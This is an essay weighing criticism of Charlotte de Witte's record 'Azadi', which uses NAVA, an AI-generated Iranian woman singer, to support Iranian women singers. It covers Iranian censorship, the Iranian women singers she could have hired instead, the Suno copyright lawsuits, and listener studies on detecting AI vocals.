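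Many people would use the word "resistance" only if the person resisting had something to lose, as Ahmadi did when she took the stage bareheaded. NAVA has nothing to lose, and de Witte risks little beyond annoying some fans. "Solidarity" would be a more accurate word for what de Witte is doing, though her own phrase is cautious enough that the difference is small.

### A government can make an AI singer too

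Critics can also point to Avin, the AI singer that Iran has promoted. The state-run channel iFilm reported in *Fajr International Music Festival comes to an end* that the festival's organisers unveiled Avin at the closing ceremony in Tehran's Vahdat Hall, where it performed. The culture minister, Abbas Salehi, attended. The festival's secretary said in Iran Daily's *Fajr festival brings AI to the fore* (2026) that the festival had made "the responsible use of artificial intelligence" one of its priorities.

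Avin is a woman's name, and a woman, Fatemeh Agahi, conceived and managed the project. If Avin sang alone in a female voice, then the ministry that keeps women from singing solo in front of men allowed a computer to do so in front of its minister. The most worrying form of the objection is that a government could fill its stages with artificial women who never take off a headscarf or add a political verse, and tell foreign visitors that women's voices are welcome in Iran. The more audiences abroad accept an AI singer as a stand-in for Iranian women, the easier that would be.

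De Witte's defenders can fairly answer that the state recruits human singers too. In June 2026, a state-backed religious celebration in Tehran featured Gheysar, a pop singer who had lived in Los Angeles for nearly four decades (Sinaiee, 2026, *Iran turns to LA-based singer for state-backed religious event*). Nobody concludes from this that exiled pop singers are useless to the opposition, and the same reasoning applies to AI singers.

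The comparison with Gheysar is limited because he could have declined the invitation, and a singer who regrets an appearance can say so afterwards. NAVA and Avin perform whatever their makers give them. With free tools, a government supporter could produce a convincing imitation of NAVA singing in praise of the state. Ahmadi could tell people that an imitation of her voice wasn't hers, but NAVA's listeners would have to rely on Mehr to tell them.

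## The case for hiring an Iranian woman instead

De Witte's safety argument applies to women who live in Iran. Many Iranian singers live elsewhere, so a critic can accept everything she wrote about arrests and still object to the record. "Azadi" is about women whom the state has silenced, yet as far as anyone knows no woman sings on it. A man designed the AI singer used in place of a vocalist, who would normally receive a fee and a credit.

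The Human Rights Foundation (2026) attributes Ahmadi's sentence of 74 lashes to her filmed performance of "Javanan-e Vatan", NAVA's best-known song. The court objected to the whole concert, but the song did contribute to her sentence. It also helped bring NAVA, an invented woman, more than 13 million views. Rahmani (2025), in *Voice of Resistance*, counted about 2.8 million YouTube views for Ahmadi's concert by September 2025.

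Critics who ask why de Witte did not hire an Iranian woman may be objecting that an Iranian singer lost work, that Iranian women lost the chance to decide the record's message, or that de Witte and Mehr spoke for Iranian women without asking them. Iranian women musicians have said much that is relevant to these objections, though they were talking about their own careers, not NAVA.

### The missing job

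De Witte had hired Di Napoli for "Sanctum" because she wanted that particular voice. She said in Electronic Groove's *Listen to Charlotte de Witte's new release 'Sanctum'* that Di Napoli's "mystical touch" can put a dance floor into a trance. The site describes hypnotic vocal loops on one track and an ambient piece at the end. Parts like these don't need a star who can carry a whole pop song, so many singers could have sung the equivalent part on "Azadi".

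Paid work is also scarcer for Iranian women than for most European vocalists. Rahmani, who played in ensembles in Iran, writes that women who sing solo at private concerts there are not paid. Faravaz Farvardin, an exiled singer, said in The Berliner's *Raising their Voices* that women in Iran sing "for love, not money" because of the danger.

It is less clear that anyone lost a job. A singer loses work to AI in the ordinary sense when a producer who would have hired her uses a model instead. De Witte may well have got the idea for "Azadi" from NAVA's success, in which case there would have been no record, and no job for a singer, without NAVA. The complaint then becomes that de Witte could have given an Iranian woman a place on the record and did not. This is weaker, because nobody is entitled to a place on someone else's record. But de Witte made "Azadi" in support of Iranian women, so critics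 can fairly ask what it does for them apart from the donation.

### Who decides what the singer is like

A vocalist can refuse a line, suggest a better one or choose what to wear in the publicity picture. Mehr makes such decisions for NAVA. He is Iranian by birth, so "Azadi" did not exclude Iranians, but it may have excluded Iranian women. The coverage doesn't name a lyricist, so a woman could have written the lyrics, although de Witte would have had good reason to mention it.

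This complaint has some force because Iranian women singers often describe their problem as one of control. Golazin Ardestani, who left Iran in 2011, said of the authorities, "They controlled my voice, my body, my agency" (Index on Censorship, *Golazin Ardestani*, 2024). Mehr has complete control over NAVA's voice, body and opinions, so the character is an odd emblem for women who want control of their own. He has coerced nobody, though, and it would be absurd to compare him with the Iranian state.

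Real singers also differ from anything an admirer would invent. In Iran, Faravaz sang soft, romantic, jazz-inspired songs. According to *Faravaz Farvardin on singing her way to freedom* (Bateman, 2025), she grew angry in exile and wrote "Mullah", a song about making love to a cleric. She is plus-sized, and told Bateman about the pressure on women in Iran to look perfect. NAVA, with pale skin and high cheekbones, looks more like the women in beauty advertising. Mehr could have given the character Faravaz's build or her rude sense of humour, but nobody was there to insist on it.

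The Iranian DJ and producer Nesa Azadikhah chose her own subject for "My World", an EP due out in January 2025 that was to give half its proceeds to women prisoners in Iran. Its four tracks are about important parts of her life, including her partner and her dogs, according to Ross in *Nesa Azadikhah to release new EP fundraising for women prisoners in Iran*. A foreign producer looking for a voice of the oppressed would be unlikely to choose such personal subjects.

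### Speaking for people without asking them

A few months before "Azadi", Romanians had a very similar argument about Lolita Cercel, an AI-generated singer whose videos had drawn millions of views. DW covered it in April in *Virtual Romanian singer goes viral but sparks criticism* (2026). A graphic designer who calls himself Tom created Cercel after reading a 1941 book of poems about Roma people. The poet was not Roma, and neither is Tom, who says Cercel is "simply a woman from the Balkans".

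Alex Stan, a Roma human rights activist, did not believe him. He argued that the name, the look, the musical style and the references to spiritual practices all point to a Romani woman, whose experiences neither Tom nor his character could relate to. Stan said that plenty of Roma artists want to become known, and that the project seems like a platform for Romani music "but without Romani people". Another activist, Alexandra Fin, said that people often devalue real Roma artists while a virtual one succeeds, which she blamed on racism.

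Tom answered that art need not come from personal experience. In a video he made for DW, Cercel says that a crime novelist doesn't have to be a murderer. That is a good defence of writing about people unlike oneself, but it does little to defend claiming to represent them. De Witte makes that claim and Tom doesn't, so on this point "Azadi" is easier to criticise than Cercel's songs.

"Azadi" is harder to criticise on other points. Mehr comes from the country whose women NAVA depicts, he works under his own name, and the track's proceeds go to charity. Tom's critics, by contrast, accuse him of making money from the hardships of a minority he doesn't belong to.

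Stan did not object to outsiders as such. He praised the Bosnian musician Goran Bregović, who became famous with music influenced by Romani culture after years of working with Romani musicians, and the German producer Shantel, who also used real musicians. By his standard, a Belgian may make a record about Iranian women if she works with some of them on it.

The National reported that Mehr used his female followers' faces to make NAVA's. He could argue that Iranian women therefore took part, but even a woman who gladly lent her face had no say in the songs. Mehr also says that people wanted to see themselves represented in the character, according to eWeek, citing the Guardian. Many probably did, but this is his account of their wishes.

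Hiring a singer would not have fully settled the dispute. MADANii, a Berlin singer and the daughter of Iranian refugees, told The Berliner that she wouldn't call herself a representative of Iranian culture. She grew up in Bavaria and has been to Iran only twice. Another Berlin performer, the Tehran-born Dornika Kazerani, said that people in the West emphasise what Iranians went through in Iran and don't want to hear about their lives in Germany. Either woman might have turned down the role de Witte gave NAVA. But a human singer can speak for herself, so nobody needs her to represent millions of others.

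An artist can also draw attention to silenced women without inventing one. For her series *Listen*, Newsha Tavakolian photographed real women while they sang, so viewers see them singing but hear nothing. Siamdoust put Tavakolian's photograph of the electro-rock musician Maral Afsharian on the cover of her book to point to the absence of women's voices in public. The series shows particular women who have been silenced, whereas people who listen to NAVA hear a voice without learning about any such woman.

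In a statement reproduced in Kolbar News' *Women's Voices, the Echo of Freedom, Grows Louder and Stronger*, activists asked artists inside and outside Iran to support women's singing and make it a global movement. The signatories declared their support for "all female singers". A record without a female singer helps them only indirectly, although de Witte could say that she has done what such appeals ask.

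### Singers de Witte could have asked

The most obvious candidate is Nava Golchini, a human singer who already performs as NAVA, the name credited on "Azadi". She was using it by May 2023, more than two years before Mehr's character appeared. Golchini left Iran at 16 or 17 and now works in Milan, singing in Persian, English and Italian. Linecheck lists an Asian tour and several producers she has worked with.

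Golchini's debut album, *Gabbeh*, came out in November 2025 and is named after a thick carpet into which nomadic women weave a record of their lives. One track, made with the British producer Loraine James, includes recordings of the 2022 protests, according to Withers's *An Iranian exile's rebellion in sound*. Golchini told Withers that she wanted to be a role model for younger girls in Iran and show them that they can dress and experiment as they like. She told Glamcult, a fashion and culture magazine, that the hardest part of the business was finding concerts that match her values, as a benefit record for women's rights presumably would have.

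She does not seem to have commented publicly on the shared name. Her interviews about *Gabbeh* don't mention the AI singer, but they date from around the album's release, before most people had heard of it. She also doesn't seem to avoid everything connected with AI. The composer Gadi Sassoon's project 555n produced her single "Gaz", and *Visceral Future-Pop Artist NAVA Shares 'Gaz' Single*, published by Afro-disiac, describes the project as covering AI art as well as music production. An Iranian woman could work with people who make AI art and still do the singing herself.

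Faravaz would have suited the theme equally well. Her debut album, released in May 2025, is also called *Azadi* and mixes pop and electronica with Iranian folk music. She founded The Right to Sing, an organisation that raises money for Iranian women singers. Parisa Eskandari, who moved from Tehran to Germany at age three, has released two singles with the well-known British producer Tricky on his label. They met by chance in a café, which suggests that a famous producer can find an Iranian singer without an elaborate search.

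The collaborator need not have been a singer. Azadikhah and another artist, AIDA, had earlier released the compilation *Woman, Life, Freedom* on Azadikhah's label. De Witte could have invited Azadikhah to produce or remix one of the three tracks. This would have kept NAVA's vocals and still given an Iranian woman a credit and a say in the music.

### Danger outside Iran

The best reply to the list of names above is that leaving Iran doesn't make a singer safe. Eskandari received German police protection after she released "Chador", a song whose video attacks the Iranian government. Faravaz learned during a 2018 visit to Berlin that she would probably go to jail if she returned to Iran, and she told Bateman that she still doesn't feel safe. Bateman notes that the Iranian state has kidnapped and killed dissidents abroad. Golchini can no longer travel to Iran safely because she supported the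 2022 protests, according to *NAVA Explores Exile, Protest, and Personal History on 'Gabbeh'* (Corsini, 2025).

A singer's relatives are a harder problem, because they may still live in Iran and have not agreed to the risk. A member of Ahmadi's family would speak to The Philadelphia Inquirer only anonymously, for fear of reprisals. Golchini told Glamcult she worries that something will happen to a loved one while she cannot go back. De Witte might reasonably want to avoid adding to such worries.

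Peters writes on Johan schrijft that Iran's rulers would dislike an Iranian artist's link with FEMENA, and this is surely right. FEMENA's *Four Years in Prison for Singing* demands that the authorities overturn the prison sentences of a singer and two managers of the venue where she sang, and end the ban on women's solo singing. A prosecutor could use a public link with FEMENA as a second accusation against a woman in Tehran, on top of her singing.

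This argument is weaker for Faravaz, who already runs her own organisation for women singers, and for anyone else who has openly opposed the government for years. Another song would make Faravaz more visible and perhaps put her in more danger, but she has accepted that kind of danger before. De Witte also chose where the money would go, so if FEMENA's name had been the obstacle, she could have picked a less political charity or donated separately.

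Above all, an Iranian singer living abroad can judge the risk to herself and her family better than de Witte can. De Witte could have described the project to such a singer and let her decide, but she has not said whether she asked anyone. Using NAVA looks considerate if several women declined out of fear for their relatives, but the danger does much less to explain the choice if de Witte never asked.

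### A singer without a faction

Iranians abroad disagree bitterly about the war and about who should govern Iran afterwards. New Lines Magazine reported that some justified civilian suffering under the bombing as the side effects of "chemotherapy". A human singer is likely to have taken a side, or to come under pressure to take one. Naz, a London-born singer and dancer interviewed in The Jerusalem Post, supports Reza Pahlavi, the son of the last shah. She appeared in a video celebrating Khamenei's death, and some feminists criticised parts of the video as patriarchal. If de Witte had chosen her, many Iranians would have taken "Azadi" for a monarchist record.

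Feminist protest can also bring hostility. Faravaz was insulted and sometimes isolated after she joined a demonstration in Cologne topless in October 2022, according to Global Voices' *Portraits of exile* (2024). Hajipour, who stayed in Iran, lost some of his admirers just for applying for a permit. In a post quoted by Iran International, a journalist in Tehran called the attacks on Hajipour a lynching by the mob.

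NAVA has no voting record, no old interviews and no family name linked to a party. Monarchists and republicans can both feel that the character sings for them, which may be part of why "Javanan-e Vatan" spread so widely. This is a real advantage for a foreign DJ who wants to support Iranian women without entering exile politics.

NAVA's neutrality is also fragile, because it lasts only while Mehr keeps his own politics out of the songs. "Azadi" is already less neutral than the old patriotic poem, since its title comes from the slogan of 2022 and it benefits a feminist organisation. Human singers can offer neutrality too. Chavoshi, for example, brought Iranians together during the war.

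### Four ways to make the same record

De Witte could have released three tracks with the same titles on her own label, and given all proceeds to FEMENA, whichever voice she chose. She could have used an anonymous singer in Iran, a diaspora singer, a voice clone of a woman who agreed to it, or NAVA.

| Voice on the record | Who bears the risk | Who gets a fee | Who chooses the words | Whom the authorities could identify |
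|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous singer in Iran | The singer and anyone who helps her record | The singer, if money can reach her safely | The singer and de Witte | Possibly the singer, from her voice or the payment |
| Diaspora singer | The singer and perhaps her relatives in Iran | The singer | The singer and de Witte | The singer |
| Consenting woman's voice clone | The woman, above all if she lives in Iran | The woman, for the use of her voice | Whoever operates the clone, within limits she sets | The woman, if de Witte credits her or listeners recognise her |
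| NAVA | Mainly people in Iran who share the songs | Perhaps Mehr, on terms not made public | Probably Mehr and de Witte | Mehr and de Witte |

The anonymous singer and the people around her would be in the most danger. Rahmani describes a January 2025 performance at Roo-be-roo, a small cultural institute in Tehran, where the singer Fatima Torabi appeared without a headscarf in a programme that included songs about women and the hijab. Five weeks later, officers arrested Hiwa Seyfizade during her concert at what appears to be the same venue. She has since been sentenced to four years in prison. The venue's director received ten years and its public relations manager seven, according to FEMENA. Anyone in Tehran who lent a microphone or a quiet room for "Azadi" would have to consider the risk of a similar sentence.

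The singer could disguise her voice. Rahmani lists voice alteration among the ways women have got round the ban, such as by imitating children in children's songs. A techno producer can change a voice much further with software. But the more de Witte altered it, the harder it would be for listeners to tell it from an AI-generated vocal, and the public would have only de Witte's word that a woman had sung. Paying the singer would be awkward too. The description of Azadikhah's EP mentions sanctions and government surveillance as reasons to plan help for prisoners carefully, and it names no recipients.

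Cloning an Iranian woman's voice has few advantages over hiring her to sing. If Ahmadi, whom the court banned from artistic work for two years, let de Witte clone her voice, she could truthfully say that she had not sung a note of "Azadi". But that might not protect her, because the court in Qom convicted production staff who hadn't sung either. A woman who lives abroad could sing the song herself, which would give her more control over the result and leave no voice model that somebody might later use for songs she hates.

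That leaves the diaspora singer, who does better on pay, credit and control of the words, and NAVA, which does better on safety. If the singer already criticises the government openly under her own name, as Faravaz and Golchini do, the extra danger is probably small enough that hiring her would have been the better choice. NAVA makes more sense than a singer who has kept out of politics so that she can still visit her parents in Tehran.

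De Witte could also have given one track to a diaspora singer and the other two to NAVA, or had them sing together. Asking a woman in Iran to write the lyrics would have been even simpler. Lyrics wouldn't have revealed her voice, and she could have sent them without involving a studio, musicians or a venue. Sending and paying for them would still have carried some risk, and the singing would still have come from software, but the words would have been those of a woman living under the ban. If a woman in Iran did write the lyrics to "Azadi", de Witte could answer part of the criticism by saying so, with the writer's consent and without naming her.

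## The objection to AI voices in any music, and techno's history with machines

Some people dislike AI voices in any music, whatever cause it supports. They would have objected to the singing in "Azadi" even if a woman in Tehran had written every word.

People who object to AI voices in any music usually give some mixture of three reasons: AI companies trained their models on musicians' recordings without permission or payment, the resulting songs compete with those musicians, and a voice with no life behind it has nothing to express. These objections need different answers. Licences could settle the complaint about permission, but a licensed model might take more work from singers than an unlicensed one, because businesses could use it without fear of a lawsuit. Licensing also wouldn't satisfy someone who finds artificial voices empty.

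### What Suno copied

It is unclear what software produced NAVA's vocals. Suno is one of the most widely used text-to-song services, and lawsuits by record companies have revealed much about its training data. In 2024 it told a court that the data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. In September 2026 it admitted downloading audio from YouTube, as Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* (2026) reported, and said it had trained its model on tens of millions of recordings.

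A collection that large very probably includes Persian singing, some of it by women who publish on YouTube because they can't perform on stage. If Mehr used Suno, an AI singer meant to represent silenced women may have been trained partly on those women's own recordings, without their knowledge. That is how the general objection to AI applies most directly to "Azadi". The women would also find it hard to sue in the United States. Iran hasn't joined the main international copyright treaties, so American law generally doesn't protect songs first published there.

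Defenders of AI voices usually point out, correctly, that human singers also learn from other people's records and nobody expects them to ask permission. But a singer who grew up on Shajarian's albums can give only one performance at a time, while Suno sells performances to anyone who wants them. Suno had more than 2 million paying subscribers and over $300 million in annual recurring revenue by February 2026, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026).

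### The American lawsuits

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued Suno and its rival Udio in June 2024. Both defendants rely on fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Suno argues that it copies recordings only in a "back-end technological process" that the public never sees, to make a new product that does not infringe copyright.

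The court hasn't ruled on this argument. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, and both sides have until 22 June 2027 to file the motions that could decide the case without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). A ruling is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027.

The companies' claims against Suno have grown. The original case covers 560 recordings. After seeing Suno's training data, the companies tried to add 61,026 more, and when the judge refused, they filed a second suit over 60,202, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). In the first case they are asking for up to $150,000 per recording. At that rate, the second could in theory cost Suno about $9 billion, more than the $5.4 billion at which investors valued the company in June. Suno wants the second case paused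 until the court rules on fair use. Sony has also sued Udio again, over 30,117 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*.

The record companies also accuse Suno of bypassing the technical protection that YouTube uses to prevent downloads. Suno calls this claim a way to get around fair use. Its lawyers argue that the law forbids bypassing controls on access to a work, but not controls on copying it. Udio made a similar argument in New York, where a judge let Sony's claim go ahead in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026)). The ruling allows Sony to try to prove its claim but doesn't decide whether the claim is true.

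Suno's best precedent is a ruling about books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup called Anthropic's use of books to train its language models "quintessentially transformative" and compared the models to a reader who hopes to become a writer (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later settled with the owners of the works for $1.5 billion. The record companies answer that music is different because Suno's songs compete with the recordings it learned from (Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*, 2026). According to Suno, the companies don't appear to allege that its songs copy their recordings. The court may therefore have to decide whether large numbers of new songs can count as harm even if none of them copies an old one.

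### The German rulings

On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely against Suno in a case brought by GEMA, the society that licenses music for German composers, lyricists and publishers. GEMA had sued over six well-known songs, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". For each song, it entered the original lyrics, the title and a style into Suno between four and 176 times, until the output was very close to the original tune.

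According to the law firm CMS, Suno had argued that its model contains only mathematical patterns, not songs. The judges found instead that two older versions of the model had memorised the six works, meaning that the works could be reproduced from them. They applied American law to the training, which took place in the United States, and decided all four fair use factors against Suno. On market harm, they cited YouTube tutorials on making covers of famous songs with Suno. One of GEMA's claims failed because a song that may take 176 attempts to retrieve is not available whenever the public wants it. These details come from SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026).

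The court has not yet set damages, and Suno said it was considering an appeal (Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026)). American judges don't have to follow a Munich court's reading of American law.

The same chamber had ruled against OpenAI in November 2025 because ChatGPT memorised and reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs, Thyagarajan reported in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*. OpenAI has appealed, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*.

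The Suno ruling is narrower than GEMA's celebrations suggest. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* summarises it as holding that unlicensed training infringes copyright if fairly simple prompts can make the model reproduce the works. The ruling doesn't settle whether unlicensed training on a song infringes if the model never reproduces it. The dispute was also about melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement, not voices, so a singer whose tone and phrasing a model has learned gains very little from the ruling unless she also wrote the song.

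### What a licence covers

Some record companies have made deals instead. Warner settled with Suno in November 2025, and the music companies BMG and Believe followed in 2026. On 9 September 2026, Suno replaced all its models with a new generation, v6. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, said in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) that the company had trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and user data and had used nothing from Universal or Sony.

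Those two companies dispute this, alleging that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Suno says the user data only records which of two versions of a song people preferred. But many of those versions presumably came from the older models, so v6 may still depend indirectly on the recordings it was supposedly trained without.

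If Mehr used Suno, NAVA's early songs came from the older, unlicensed models. The vocals on "Azadi" could have come from either the older or the newer models, depending on whether he made them before or after 9 September. They probably didn't come from Udio in its present form. Udio has deals with Universal, Warner and others, but its users can't export their songs from the platform, so a DJ couldn't put one on a record.

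A licence also doesn't mean the singers agreed. Warner decided which music to give Suno, and Brody says the rightsholders are responsible for distributing their share of the revenue. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued Warner and Universal over money from AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). Suno promises later products in which individual artists can choose to take part and get paid, which would come much closer to what the critics want.

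The deals may weaken Suno's legal defence. The music publisher Reservoir, which sued in October over 1,050 compositions, argues that Suno practically admitted by signing them that a working market for training licences exists (Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026)). If such a market exists, musicians whose work Suno took for free lost a fee they could have charged.

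### How much musicians are losing

The best measurements of AI music come from Deezer, a French streaming service that runs its own detection tool. When Deezer introduced the tool in January 2025, it found 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to Music Business Worldwide (2026). Later counts put AI-generated music at a third of daily uploads (Music In Africa, *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*), 44% (Deezer, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 2026) and more than 50% (Deezer, *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026).

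| When | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | more than 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | no figure |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| June 2026 (peak) | 90,000 | more than 50% | 1–3% |

In July, RouteNote reported the latest figure for AI tracks' share of streams on Deezer. Deezer classed 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 as fraudulent, typically from bots that play a track over and over to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams on the service. Deezer doesn't pay for the fraudulent plays it detects, so on Deezer, at least, AI music has taken very little from human musicians so far.

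The figures may differ on other services, since Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. Deezer also has an interest in promoting its own detector. The figures cover only fully AI-generated tracks, so they would exclude a techno record with human production and an AI singer, as "Azadi" appears to be.

The losses that matter most here also don't appear in streaming data, because they are recording sessions that never happen. A producer who needs a few sung phrases normally pays a vocalist for a session. Demo singers, who record rough versions of songs for other people, are especially vulnerable. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios that he uses Suno to turn rough ideas into demos before finishing them with his producers. This saves him money and effort, but in some cases it would also replace a paid singer.

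The large losses that people quote are forecasts. The best known comes from a 2024 study by the consultancy PMP Strategy, which predicted that AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. CISAC, the international confederation of societies like GEMA, commissioned the study, and CISAC's members earn their money from the kind of licence fees that the study supports. The forecast could still come true, but it assumes far more replacement of human music than Deezer has measured.

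Public opinion is mostly on the critics' side. In an eight-country Ipsos survey commissioned by Deezer (2025), 73% of respondents said it was unethical for AI companies to use copyrighted material without the original artist's clear approval, and 70% thought fully AI-generated music threatened musicians' livelihoods. The first figure is good evidence of people's values, but the second measures only their expectations. According to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), the data company Luminate also found declining interest in AI music, though about a third of respondents were indifferent.

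### Techno's machines

Fans of techno can reply that their music has always come from machines. The producers who created it in Detroit in the 1980s used drum machines such as Roland's TR-808 and TR-909 in place of a drummer. Many of them admired Kraftwerk, the German group that used a vocoder to make its voices sound robotic. Some musicians objected to machines then too, and in 1982 a London branch of the British Musicians' Union voted for a ban on synthesisers and drum machines because members feared for their jobs.

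This is a good answer to anyone who says artificial sounds have no place in dance music or that machine music must be cold. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about work, because some session drummers did lose jobs. The union was right about what the machines could do, though it was wrong to think a ban would help.

It also depends on how much a text-to-song model resembles the older machines. With a drum machine, the producer chooses where each beat falls. A vocoder splits a person's voice into frequency bands, measures how loud each band is over time, and shapes a synthesiser's sound to match. The tone is artificial, but the person still supplies the words and the timing. With a singing synthesiser like Vocaloid, the user writes the melody. A text-to-song model can generate the whole performance from a written request.

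The Munich judges faced a similar question over the copied songs, and held Suno responsible rather than the user because simple prompts did not control the specific content of the result. They were applying copyright law and did not need to decide who the artist was. But if a user who types in lyrics and a style has too little control to be blamed for the melody, it is hard to see how they can take much credit for the performance.

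Mehr may have done far more than type a prompt, and Suno's newest models let users change a single line or chorus. The model becomes more like an instrument as a person makes more of these decisions.

Techno producers have also long welcomed results they didn't plan. The squelching sound of acid house came from Chicago producers turning the knobs of a Roland bass machine, the TB-303, to see what would happen. DJs express themselves largely by choosing and combining records that other people made. Someone who accepts DJing as art can't consistently say that choosing among a model's outputs is never art.

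But the TB-303 contained nobody's recordings. Its circuits produced the tone, so no bass player had to supply a performance. The history of machines in techno therefore doesn't address the complaint about consent, for which the closest precedent is sampling.

### The women on early house records

In 1989 the Italian group Black Box had a huge hit with "Ride on Time". Its producers had sampled the vocals from the American singer Loleatta Holloway's 1980 record "Love Sensation" without crediting her, and a French model, Katrin Quinol, mimed to them on television. Holloway's lawyers eventually obtained a settlement. Martha Wash sang on several later Black Box songs, and Quinol mimed to those as well. Wash also sang the shouted chorus of C+C Music Factory's "Gonna Make You Sweat", but a different woman appeared in the video. Wash sued and reached settlements, and many people say she made proper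 vocal credits normal in dance music.

De Witte's defenders can point out that dance music fans still love these records, though the producers treated the singers far worse than de Witte has treated anyone. An AI-generated vocal at least doesn't take one woman's best performance and present another woman as the singer. It is odd for a fan to enjoy "Ride on Time" with a clear conscience and be outraged by "Azadi".

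I think the critics can use it better, though.

Holloway and Wash got money and recognition because listeners could identify their voices. A singer whose recordings are among tens of millions in a model's training data can't prove that a line in "Azadi" is hers. The industry also found a fairer way to use another singer's voice. In 1991 Marky Mark and the Funky Bunch sampled "Love Sensation" for "Good Vibrations" and named Holloway as the featured singer, and the song reached number one in the United States.

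The pictures are also awkward for de Witte. Black Box's producers had a fashion model front another singer's vocals because they thought she would sell more records. Mehr chose NAVA's face carefully too, and it dominates the publicity picture.

### A voice with no life behind it

The Australian DJ and producer Teneil Throssell, who performs as HAAi, puts the complaint about expression more positively. "The most human thing you can do is tell your own story," she told Martin in *HAAi & Mighty*. She expects AI to harm musicians' jobs, but thinks they can still offer their own stories.

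Taken strictly, this objection would also rule out much human singing. Singers often perform other people's words, and "Javanan-e Vatan" has moved Iranians for a century, sung by people who weren't alive when Qazvini wrote it. The words express his grief whoever sings them. An AI-generated vocal can also convey a writer's meaning, so the claim that it expresses nothing goes too far.

In much techno the singer's life hardly matters. A voice may repeat two words for six minutes, and the producer treats it as one more texture. The general objection to AI voices is weak for a track like that. It is stronger for "Azadi" because de Witte asks people to hear NAVA as a stand-in for silenced women, and NAVA can't vouch for the words as Ahmadi can.

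### What artists, venues and shops have done

HAAi's album *HUMANiSE*, released in October 2025, is partly a reaction to AI in music. She named it after a function in a vocal plugin that makes a processed voice sound more human, which she found absurd. She doesn't use AI to produce music, though she uses ChatGPT for organising and general questions. Besides her own singing, the album features Alexis Taylor of the band Hot Chip, the rapper KAM-BU, the choir TRANS VOICES and a gospel choir, according to a press release reproduced by Hogwood (2025), in *New music*. She described the album's idea as "a machine with a human heart", so she apparently doesn't object to machines in general.

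Live venues have faced the issue too. On 1 July 2026 the musician Aidan Sammut played at Bootleggers, a Sydney venue, and learned that an earlier act on the bill, Afro Charles, used AI. He complained that nobody had told the other performers or the public. Jenke (2026), in *Music Services Agency Good Intent Responds Following AI Artist Booking Controversy*, describes a post in which Sammut raised all three general objections by calling the technology a product of large-scale theft, saying it robbed human musicians of opportunities, and arguing that live music appeals to people because it is raw and human.

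Rob Carroll, who runs the booking agency Good Intent, took full responsibility. He said an agent had described the act as a producer who used live vocals, and that he hadn't checked its social media. Good Intent and the venue promised to donate to Support Act, a charity for music workers, and Carroll said they would never knowingly book people who use AI to generate music.

The case is less clear-cut than the apology implies. Afro Charles is a pop project by Damian Amamoo, who writes the lyrics, produces the songs and, according to the act's biography, sings live alongside its artificial voices. Each act at the event kept the money from tickets sold with its own code, so Amamoo wasn't paid out of the other performers' sales, though a human act did lose a place on the bill. Much of the anger was also about secrecy, whereas de Witte told her fans about NAVA before the record came out.

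Carroll's rule would bar de Witte from playing at his events, although she produces techno herself and used AI only for a singer. In January 2026, the online music shop Bandcamp also announced a ban on music made wholly or in substantial part by AI. "Azadi" is not wholly AI-generated, but its only singer is, so a strict moderator could reasonably remove it. It is unclear whether Beatport, the download shop where many techno DJs buy their music, has a comparable rule.

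## Whether listeners can hear that a voice is AI, and what knowing changes

The fan who called AI voices unfeeling already knew that NAVA was artificial, because de Witte had announced it. The fan may have been reacting to something audible, such as flat phrasing or a metallic tone, or to the knowledge that nobody was singing. The fan may not be able to tell which, since what people know about a voice usually affects how they hear it.

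Researchers use two kinds of experiment to pull these apart. In a blind identification test, they play recordings without naming the source and ask listeners which ones are AI. If listeners do no better than guessing, they can't hear the source in that music. In a label experiment, researchers play the same recording to everyone but tell some listeners that a person made it and others that an AI did. They assign the labels at random and compare the ratings:

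effect of knowing = average rating with the "AI" label − average rating with the "human" label

The sound is identical under both labels, so it can't explain the difference in ratings. A listener who couldn't identify any of the AI songs in the blind test could still rate a song lower after seeing it labeled "AI".

### Listening blind

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful blind test for this dispute. The test paired songs that ordinary Suno users had posted on Reddit with songs by independent human artists, and asked people to pick out the AI song. Each participant heard two pairs matched at random and two matched by software for close similarity. The researchers kept 308 listeners who passed an attention check and recognised none of the songs.

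Every pair contained exactly one AI song. Listeners who picked one song as AI were right 53% of the time on random pairs, which is no better than guessing, 66% on similar pairs, and 75% on similar pairs with lyrics. These rates leave out the 43% of answers in which people said both songs were AI, neither was, or they couldn't tell. When those answers are included, only 34% were right.

Similar pairs were probably easier to judge because an odd-sounding voice stands out when two songs are otherwise alike. Two random songs differ in so many ways that the oddness could pass for style. Someone who plays "Azadi" doesn't hear a matching human version alongside it, though a fan who knows "Sanctum" has something close to one.

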